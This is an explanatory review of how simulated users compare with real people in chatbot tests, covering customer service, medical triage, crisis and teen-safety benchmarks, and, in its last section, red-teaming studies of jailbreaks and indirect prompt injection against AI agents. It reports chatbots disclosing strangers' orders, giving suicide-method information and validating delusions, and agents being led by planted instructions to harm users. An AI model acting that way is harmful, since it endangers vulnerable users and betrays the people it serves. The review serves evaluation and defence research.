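People used three words or fewer in 29 percent of their messages, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, about three times as often as people were.

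Simulated customers also volunteered more information. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed a name and postcode, couldn't say which order it was, and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. In a comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43 percent of its words in its first two messages, while people wrote 32 percent of theirs. If simulated users in a crisis test are equally forthcoming, they will give the chatbot more information than a real person would.

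People were blunter than simulated customers when something went wrong. In an airline task where the chatbot found the wrong booking, the human customer told it so and then repeated the complaint. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the chatbot to add three bags to the booking it had found. Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions by matching words across all messages, so their figures don't isolate responses to the chatbot's errors. They call the overall result an "easy mode" for the chatbot. Prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person increased its calibration error.

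Outside customer service, people and simulated users also differ in how they give out information. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users as they planned trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

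Newer simulators can push back more than people do, but for different reasons. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had language models write the user's next message in real conversations where a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Among real users who replied, 20.5 percent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back 43.4 percent of the time after a challenge and 23.6 percent after an endorsement.

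Luna objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot endorsed a user's claim that a judge model rated incorrect, Luna objected 58 percent of the time, even though it was meant to hold that belief, while real users objected 12 percent of the time. This could make a safety test too easy, because a simulated user who corrects the mistake gives the chatbot a second chance that a person rarely would. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a dose is safe will usually not argue when the chatbot agrees.

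### Why specialised user models gave lower success

Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or to sound human. The chatbot succeeded less often with all four than with people, so they did not share the general-purpose simulators' problem of being too easy, but their similarity scores were only 46.9 to 67.2. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

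*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused the human conversations and found further evidence for this explanation. A language model classified the cause of each failure, after a researcher checked and corrected its labels on three batches of 100. The customer caused 21 percent of failures when people played the part, and 75 percent when UserLM did. Overall success was 61 percent with people and 22 percent with UserLM. When failures caused by the customer or the test software were left out, the success rates were much closer, at 75 percent with people and 70 percent with UserLM.

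Some conversations failed because of the simulated customer. One customer told the shop's chatbot to act as a computer terminal and then asked it for a figure skater's biography. Another approved a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the chatbot could make the change. A low success rate with a simulated user may therefore reflect only the simulated user's incompetence.

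### Eighteen tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* used only the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the chatbot. The researchers first ran all 115 tasks with each of four models as the customer. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could raise a chatbot's score by almost 9 points by changing only the simulated customer.

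To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the team ran each task five times with GPT-4o playing both chatbot and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successful runs from zero to five. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and were in nine groups, eight of about 40 people and one of 22. Each person attempted four tasks.

With participants in the United States, the chatbot succeeded 45.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in simulation. With people, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 percent. These errors, of 30.8 and 21.0 points, are in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out in the overall rate. Across all six levels of simulated success, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

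### How much is regression to the mean

Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customers. The researchers sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs, then compared people with those same runs instead of running the simulation again. A task that succeeds one time in five has a 33 percent chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the bottom group. In fresh runs, the bottom group would on average score above 0 percent and the top group below 100 percent.

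The original τ-bench results allow a rough estimate of the effect. GPT-4o had a 61 percent chance of completing a retail task on one attempt, but just under a 25 percent chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts. Those two figures indicate how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, then tasks that failed all five runs would succeed in about 13 percent of new runs, and tasks that succeeded in three of the five would still succeed in about 60 percent.

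On this estimate, regression to the mean explains a little under half of the 30.8 percent success on the hardest tasks, and would by itself produce a calibration error of about 7 points. It explains none of the shortfall on the tasks that had a 60 percent success rate in simulation. That shortfall comes from only three tasks, so a single confusing instruction could have caused much of it.

The sorting was unstable. When the researchers repeated the simulation with a prompt that limited politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. The same beta distribution predicts that about 11 would have moved even with the original prompt. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by sorting tasks by average success across all their simulators, so chance results from any one simulator had little effect on the groups.

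### Differences by dialect and age

*Lost in Simulation* also compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants identified their own race and dialect. The table shows the chatbot's success rate with each group and the calibration error in points. Each group is compared with the same simulated success rate of 50 percent.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, African American Vernacular English |
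|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The simulation's overall success rate was almost right for speakers of Standard American English, but nearly 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated runs. The dialect gap remained statistically significant after they adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

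The gap grew with age, from about 8 points among the youngest participants to about 19 among those over 55. That last figure is less certain because the older group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

In the other three countries, all the participants were aged 18 to 34. The chatbot succeeded 46.2 percent of the time with participants in India (calibration error 18.9 points), 43.7 percent in Nigeria (17.6 points) and 43.5 percent in Kenya (15.6 points). Differences in success between the countries were not statistically significant.

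The chatbot chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, in 39.0 percent of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2 percent with speakers of Standard American English. Both groups wrote about 12 words per message and were polite about equally often. A developer who validated the simulated customers only with speakers of Standard American English would have missed the higher error rate. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, and it doesn't identify what went wrong in the chatbot's understanding.

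### Why the two studies differ

Zhou and colleagues found that simulation mostly inflated success, while *Lost in Simulation* found errors in both directions and a fairly small overall difference. The choice of tasks probably explains some of this disagreement. Of the 18 tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, equal numbers always failed and always succeeded in simulation. The full retail set has a larger share of easier tasks, and GPT-4o succeeded on 67.8 percent of attempts there with a simulated customer played by the same model. Simulated success was consistently too high on the easier tasks, at least among participants under 35, so the usual mix of tasks would probably have produced a larger overstatement.

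The same test can overstate or understate a chatbot's success, depending on which model plays the customer. Kantharuban and Mueller tested three ordinary language models as customers. The success rate was 61 percent with human customers, 70 percent with GPT 5.4 Mini, and 40 percent with each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

The two teams also used different chatbots, and neither had people talk to more than one. The experiments therefore don't show whether simulated and human customers would rank chatbots in the same order. Zhou and colleagues repeated some simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the chatbot, and the ranking of the simulators stayed much the same, but they compared those simulations with the people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

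### Role-playing and the automatic score

The human customers in both studies were participants playing a role. A participant who misreads the instructions may ask for the wrong lamp, a mistake that a customer who owns the lamp is less likely to make. The automatic score still counts this as the chatbot's failure. *Lost in Simulation* examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated customers. The 62 percent is far above the 21 percent that Kantharuban and Mueller found for people, but their conversations had already been filtered for good role-playing, and they used a different chatbot and method of assigning blame. Some of the apparent gap between human and simulated customers may therefore come from people acting out a script imperfectly.

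Role-playing can also hide a gap, because a participant told to get a refund can't decide that it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales chatbot and real customers deciding whether to buy. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a judge model compared it with what the customer had written. Among customers who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages were much closer to the real ones. Neither τ-bench study could have found this difference, because both gave every customer a goal to pursue.

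The automatic score is also a poor guide to whether customers were satisfied. Participants surveyed by Zhou and colleagues considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that scored 1. Participants can be wrong, since they may not know that the chatbot has broken a policy or overlooked a cheaper item. But the score also doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a completed order.

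The τ-bench score leaves out much of what matters for safety. In one failed conversation that Kantharuban and Mueller describe, the customer gave someone else's name and email address, and the chatbot revealed that person's orders. The τ-bench formula does not penalise such a disclosure, so the chatbot would have received full marks if it had then made the right changes and given the required information.

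## Simulated and human users in health and crisis conversations

To test a medical chatbot properly, researchers have to find out what people decide to do after talking to it, because people can ignore or misunderstand good advice. In a customer-service test, by contrast, a computer can check the outcome by looking at the database at the end.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that went from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

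The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind that choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

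The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and then to simulated patients who could consult the models. The table shows averages across the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

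People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The scoring may exaggerate the drop from 94.9 percent. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be right, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. This doesn't affect the scores for course of action, because everyone had to choose exactly one option.

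### Why good advice didn't help

Much of the problem started with what people told the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. One participant seemed to hold back details to check the chatbot's suggestions against them.

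The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care.

Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as people named one afterwards. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally named, 38.7 percent were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

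A safety test that scores only the transcript can miss this kind of failure. A judge who checked whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition would have passed about two-thirds of these conversations, even though most of the people did not end up with the right answer.

### The simulated patients in the trial

GPT-4o played every simulated patient. It received the scenario and the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, to use everyday language, to keep messages fairly short and not to invent symptoms. It then talked to one of the three models and answered the questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in total.

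If a wrong answer counts as a failure, the signed gap was at least +13 percentage points for the course of action and +26 for the conditions. The simulated patients reproduced part of the difficulty of naming conditions, scoring 60.7 percent compared with 94.9 percent for the models alone. But they chose the right course of action as often as the models did alone. One possible reason is that GPT-4o still has medical knowledge when told to have none, so it may recognise which suggestion fits.

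The simulated patients also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The 300 conversations therefore gave little more information than one per combination would have.

To see whether simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, the researchers fitted a line predicting the human success rate in each scenario from the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results did not help predict which scenarios people would find hard. Each slope comes from only ten scenarios, and the margins of error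 are wide, ranging from ±0.25 to ±0.51. The true relationship could be moderately strong, but these data provide little evidence that it is.

### Tests of newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models were old by 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people who use them will do better too.

Three studies from early 2026 tested other models on written cases, without human users. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 cases to each of 22 ChatGPT models ten times. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall.

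*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to a reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the study found that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies. The reply points out that this figure comes from 33 of 64 runs on only four cases, which covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. It also argues that question format affects how often a model appears to fail, so an artificial test can exaggerate danger as well as hide it.

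In all three studies, the researchers decided what the chatbot would be told, and no patient had to act on the answer. The studies therefore can't show whether newer models have solved the problems that people had in the Oxford trial.

### VERA-MH and its clinicians

Tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis usually have no human users to compare with the simulated ones. Instead, the test developers ask clinicians to check the simulated conversations.

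In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate conversations from an early version of VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk test. They simulated 90 conversations between ten personas and three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians employed by Spring Health rated the conversations, with three rating each one. The chatbots missed signs of risk in 1.5 percent of ratings. But in 53 percent, they failed to find out whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 3.7 percent, they gave information about possible suicide methods.

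The automated judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, but it was less reliable on the most serious failures. It missed 15 to 23 percent of the cases that clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm, depending on which of four models acted as judge. False alarms roughly offset the misses overall, but a developer using the judge to find every dangerous reply would still miss some.

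The evidence for the simulated users was weaker. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians rated the users' realism at an average of 3.43 for how they presented as people with mental-health concerns and 2.89 for how they communicated. Each persona had instructions to disclose a low, moderate or high amount about its suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched the intended level only 36.5 percent of the time, about what random guessing among three equally common levels would achieve. When their ratings of suicide risk differed from the intended level, they were nearly always lower.

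Bentley and colleagues concede that the mismatch in disclosure lowers confidence in the test, because people who disclose little are the hardest for a chatbot to help. They have since changed how they generate the conversations and added personas, so these ratings don't apply directly to the May 2026 version. Belli and colleagues add that nobody knows what to compare simulated conversations with to judge whether they are realistic. Clinicians are most familiar with therapy sessions, but people tend to be more direct with chatbots than in therapy. The personas mainly reflect people in the United States, and the test is only in English.

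### An audit of nine chatbots

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, describe a test called SIM-VAIL, first released in February. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a false belief or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure.

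Concerning behaviour was common, though newer models generally did better. The behaviour tended to build up during a conversation, often because replies that would normally be supportive reinforced the person's problem. For instance, a chatbot that keeps reassuring someone with an obsessive fear can feed the need for reassurance. On a scale where 1 is harmless and 10 is clearly harmful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. When GPT-5 was used as both simulated user and judge instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9.

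To validate the test, 27 doctors in the UK and US gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. The doctors rated the realism of the user messages 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1 percent clearly artificial. Ratings of concerning behaviour had a correlation of 0.49 between a doctor and the automated judge, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, but the doctors agreed only moderately with each other. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

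Weilnhammer and colleagues say that they didn't calibrate the simulated users to real patients, and that these users are unlikely to capture the full variety of psychiatric problems. They also tested the models without the safeguards of the finished products. They interpret their results as a minimum level of risk. This is reasonable for the kinds of failure that can happen, since real patients will also behave in ways the test left out. But the failure rate could be lower with ordinary patients, because they usually aren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

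### SAFE-Teen

In November 2026, Mock, Chen and colleagues published *SAFE-Teen*, a larger test with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, which the team expanded into 983 versions. At certain points, the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as accepting or declining help. They ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, with and without an added instruction identifying the user as a teenager and explaining how to keep them safe.

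A judge model applied 22 safety criteria. The failure rate was 43.3 percent without the instruction and 24.9 percent with it. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these rates are not shares of conversations. The instruction reduced the failure rate for emotional dependence on the chatbot from 54 to 15 percent, but the rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent.

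Twelve clinicians helped design the test, and ten of them reviewed 30 conversations to check the judge. The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of the decisions where at least two of them agreed. Most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.66 on whether the chatbot had met a criterion that applied, based on only 58 cases.

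Mock and colleagues chose the model that played the teenagers based on just 24 ratings by four clinicians. The clinicians rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times, and it narrowly beat GPT-5.4 Mini. The researchers concede that no adolescents checked the replies, and that conversations of up to 20 exchanges can't show the effects of long-term use.

### What a realism rating leaves out

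Researchers often validate simulated patients by asking raters how realistic their messages are. *VeriSim* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, reports an average realism rating of 4.05 out of 5. These raters judge whether a person could have written a message, but a chatbot's failure rate depends on how often people write such messages and what they write next.

Small differences between simulated and real patients add up over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot sends patients to hospital only after they mention a particular symptom, and that each message has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it if the patient is simulated but a 10 percent chance if the patient is real. After five messages, 17 percent of simulated patients and 59 percent of real ones still haven't mentioned it. A clinician could read every message from both groups and find nothing unrealistic, yet the chatbot would fail more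 than three times as often with real patients.

SIM-VAIL provides direct evidence that two believable messages can lead to different outcomes. In about 500 conversations, the researchers took the user message just before the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply and had a language model rewrite it to be calmer, while keeping the same person, context and tone. The chatbot's replies to the calmer messages were less concerning than its replies when the researchers reran the originals. If real users would more often write the calmer version, the test exaggerates the danger, and a realism rating wouldn't reveal it.

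In SAFE-Teen's matched conversations without the safety instruction, failures involving emotional dependence were 17.6 points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. If simulated teenagers always accepted help and half of real ones declined, a test would underestimate the rate of these failures by about 9 points. How much the teenager disclosed had less effect on the failures the researchers compared.

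Simulated patients also seem to recover too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared depressed patients simulated by seven language models with a collection of human conversations. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the human messages showed the person still stuck on the problem. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn, and their messages soon became more positive. The simulated patients also wrote longer messages than the humans and differed less from one another.

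Part of this difference may come from how the conversations were produced. The human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, not recorded in clinics. A language model played the therapist for the simulated patients, though the results were similar with a second therapist model. If the finding holds for real patients, a chatbot in a simulated test will often face someone who already feels better after a few replies. It may never have to deal with a person who is still in despair an hour later. Similarly, a chatbot tested with cooperative simulated customers may never have to deal with an angry one.

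### Simulated people who are too careful

Simulated users can also be more sensible than people. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues built 30 tests from 15 published studies of how people think and act when their data or accounts are at risk. Twelve language models played the participants, and their average scores for matching the original results ranged from 50 to 64 on a scale from 0 to 100.

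The simulated participants often applied security rules too strictly. One question was about how often people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. In one set-up, 754 of 759 simulated participants gave the highest possible answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. In one of the original experiments, people revealed more sensitive information when they could control which answers would be published, but some sets of simulated participants revealed less when they had that control.

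More capable models weren't reliably better at this. GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 61.0. Li and colleagues suggest that models trained to be consistent and rational may be worse at imitating people's careless decisions.

A behaviour score of 50 means that the experimental change had no effect on the simulated participants, so the average of 56 is only slightly better than no effect. The formula also gives higher scores to larger effects, whatever the size of the effect in people, so a simulation that greatly exaggerated a human tendency could score above 95.

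Simulated users who are more cautious than real ones can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot sometimes asks for bank details it doesn't need. Many real users would type them in, but if the simulated users refuse, the test can't show what the chatbot does with the details.

### The case for simulating vulnerable people

Developers have good reason to accept these weaknesses, because some tests would be wrong to run on patients. In SIM-VAIL, simulated users with psychosis asked nine chatbots to confirm their delusions, and many of the chatbots responded badly. The same test on real patients could make them more ill. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that simulation lets researchers study questions that would be unethical or impractical to study in real conversations.

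That argument is weaker against testing with role-playing participants. Belli and colleagues rejected them for VERA-MH partly because of ethics and cost, but the Oxford trial had approval from a university ethics committee and paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. Acting out suicidal despair is more distressing than describing a headache, so the same approach may not suit a crisis test, but it could still work for many less dangerous health conversations. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions once models do well in them. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

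Testing a crisis chatbot only in simulation postpones the risk to people until the company releases it. Its first human users will then be people in crisis, usually with no researcher watching who could step in.

Simulation is easier to justify when developers use it to find faults. A chatbot that misses indirect signs of suicide risk in half of the simulated scenarios has a fault worth fixing, even if nobody knows how many teenagers express risk indirectly. SAFE-Teen also shows that telling the chatbot about the user's age and safety doesn't fix this fault. Li and colleagues consider simulated people good enough to suggest possible failures, as long as experts decide which ones are plausible and important.

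Experts may disagree about how serious a chatbot's error is. When the *SIM-UT* team tested a medical chatbot in Kenya, it referred a simulated patient with vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluators scored this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss. The team had based its personas on real conversations and asked local staff to check them. It still found that real conversations were longer and more varied than simulated ones, and concluded that developers need to keep monitoring a chatbot after release.

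## Simulated and human attackers

A simulated patient has to behave like a real patient for its test results to mean much, but a simulated attacker can be useful even if it writes messages that no person would think of, because any message that makes the chatbot fail reveals a fault. The attacker's realism matters less than its persistence, its skill and the range of attacks it can produce.

Attackers also react to what the developer does. An attacker who meets a new defence looks for a way around it and may share the result, whereas people with headaches don't describe them differently because a company has updated its chatbot. Real attackers can also keep working on a product for as long as it is available, while a test before release ends on a fixed date.

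### Counting successes

The same set of attacks can produce very different success rates, depending on what the researchers count. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, and all four rates below come from that data. The challenges are from Crucible, an online platform where people practise attacking language models, often by trying to make a model reveal a secret.

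| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An attempt that works | 1.97% |
| A person solving a particular challenge, in any number of attempts | 48.8% |
| A person solving at least one challenge | 58.9% |
| A challenge that anyone solves | 100% |

Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates based on different numbers of replies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported 89 percent success for a new attack method and 31 percent for an older one. For each harmful request, the new method had 392 replies in which a harmful answer could appear, and the older one had a single reply.

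Repeating a request may work almost as well as a clever attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its replies set to vary widely, and 83 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. Another team had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 tries each, though it used a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, and only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

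A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe systems look different. If attacks truly succeed at rate $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failed attacks, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attacks on two chatbots both succeed half the time. On the first chatbot, the judge counts 76 percent of successful attacks and 16 percent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. On the second, it counts 90 percent and 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, so checking only its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that its errors make the second chatbot look easier to attack.

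### A hundred attempts at a 1 percent chance

If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 99.3 percent after 500. A chatbot that resists 99 percent of attacks will therefore usually fail against an attacker who keeps trying for an afternoon.

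The formula exaggerates the danger when some goals are harder than others. Suppose half of an attacker's goals have a 2 percent chance per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is still 1 percent, but after 100 attempts at each goal the attacker will reach only about 43 percent of all the goals.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 people on 13 models in a public competition supported by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. The models acted as agents, reading emails, files or web pages and carrying out tasks for a user. Participants planted instructions in that material to make the agent harm its user, usually without the user noticing.

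Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model. People made about 12,000 attempts on it, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 goals, and about 0.5 percent succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, people would have reached about 80 percent of the goals, but they reached 13, or 35 percent. Some goals were probably much harder than others, and participants chose which goals to attack, so the attempts were not evenly spread. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded and people reached all 37 goals.

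Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts with a 1 percent chance of success and gains a tenth of a percentage point after every failure, the chance of success within 100 attempts is over 99 percent, compared with 63 percent without learning. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, tested the value of learning by giving a language model the same number of queries to a target in two conditions. The model reached more of its goals when it could see the result of each attack before writing the next than when it made separate attempts, and the advantage was larger with more queries.

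The way the product works can also keep attempts from being independent. If the chatbot always gives the same reply to the same message, repeating that message achieves nothing. If the company blocks an account after ten failures, the attacker in the example above has a 9.6 percent chance of success, unless they open another account.

### Two results that seem to conflict

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people using multi-turn conversations succeeded on more than 70 percent of harmful goals against defences with reported failure rates below 10 percent under automated, single-message attacks. By contrast, Mulla and colleagues found a year later that people who used automation solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for people who worked by hand.

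The two studies used the word "automated" for different things. Li and colleagues ran six existing attack programs with their standard settings. These programs had to succeed with one message, while the human attackers could hold a conversation. In Crucible, automation meant that a person had written or adapted a script. Of the 347 cases (one person on one challenge) that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, 187 also included work by hand.

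The studies also involved different targets and different people. Li and colleagues hired experienced professionals to get harmful content out of models with special defences. Crucible's users were volunteers who chose their own challenges, and 41 percent of them never solved one. Skilled users may be more likely to write scripts, which would make automation look better than it is, but people also have more reason to automate hard challenges, which would make automation look worse.

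Time limits also differed. Each professional had at most 30 minutes per goal, and up to three professionals tried each goal, while Crucible's users could continue for as long as they liked. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The second figure can't be the average for all 868 sessions they classed as automated, because those sessions would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times the manual average.

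Mulla and colleagues' method of sorting sessions may have widened the gap. They initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who tried a challenge briefly and gave up would usually count as a manual failure.

Li and colleagues counted a goal as reached if anyone who tried it succeeded, while Mulla and colleagues scored each person separately. Counting Crucible's results by challenge almost removes the difference between people working by hand, who solved at least 28 of the 30 challenges, and people using automation, who solved 29. However, this count favours people working by hand, because there were far more of them and only one had to succeed.

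Few people automated their attacks. Mulla and colleagues report that 5.2 percent of users did, but that figure matches the share of cases that were automated (347 of about 6,600), so the share of users may be different. All the data come from a platform run by Dreadnode, which employs the researchers. Dreadnode designed the challenges and gave users sample code for automating attacks, so the results may not carry over to other targets.

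The evidence doesn't show that either people or programs are better attackers in general. In 2024, people exposed faults that the available programs had missed, and on Crucible, many people who used a script did better than others who didn't.

### One program against a crowd

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* why it is difficult to compare human attackers fairly with programs. The people in an open competition range from experts to beginners, and some send the same attack repeatedly, so the average participant's performance is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. A person also needs much more time per attempt than a program does, so counting attempts makes programs look inefficient even when they finish sooner.

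One study compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly revised its attacks using feedback on earlier ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

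The comparison was between a crowd of people and a single run of the search program. If 300 weak attackers each had an independent 2 percent chance of succeeding in a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have improved the search's results considerably.

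By 2026, OpenAI had trained a language model called GPT-Red to attack other models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios from the first round of the public competition, compared with 13 percent for people, both against GPT-5.1. But people in the competition reached at least 35 percent of the goals against every model, and Wallace and colleagues describe the results as averages. The 13 percent is therefore probably an average over individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios that people as a group could break.

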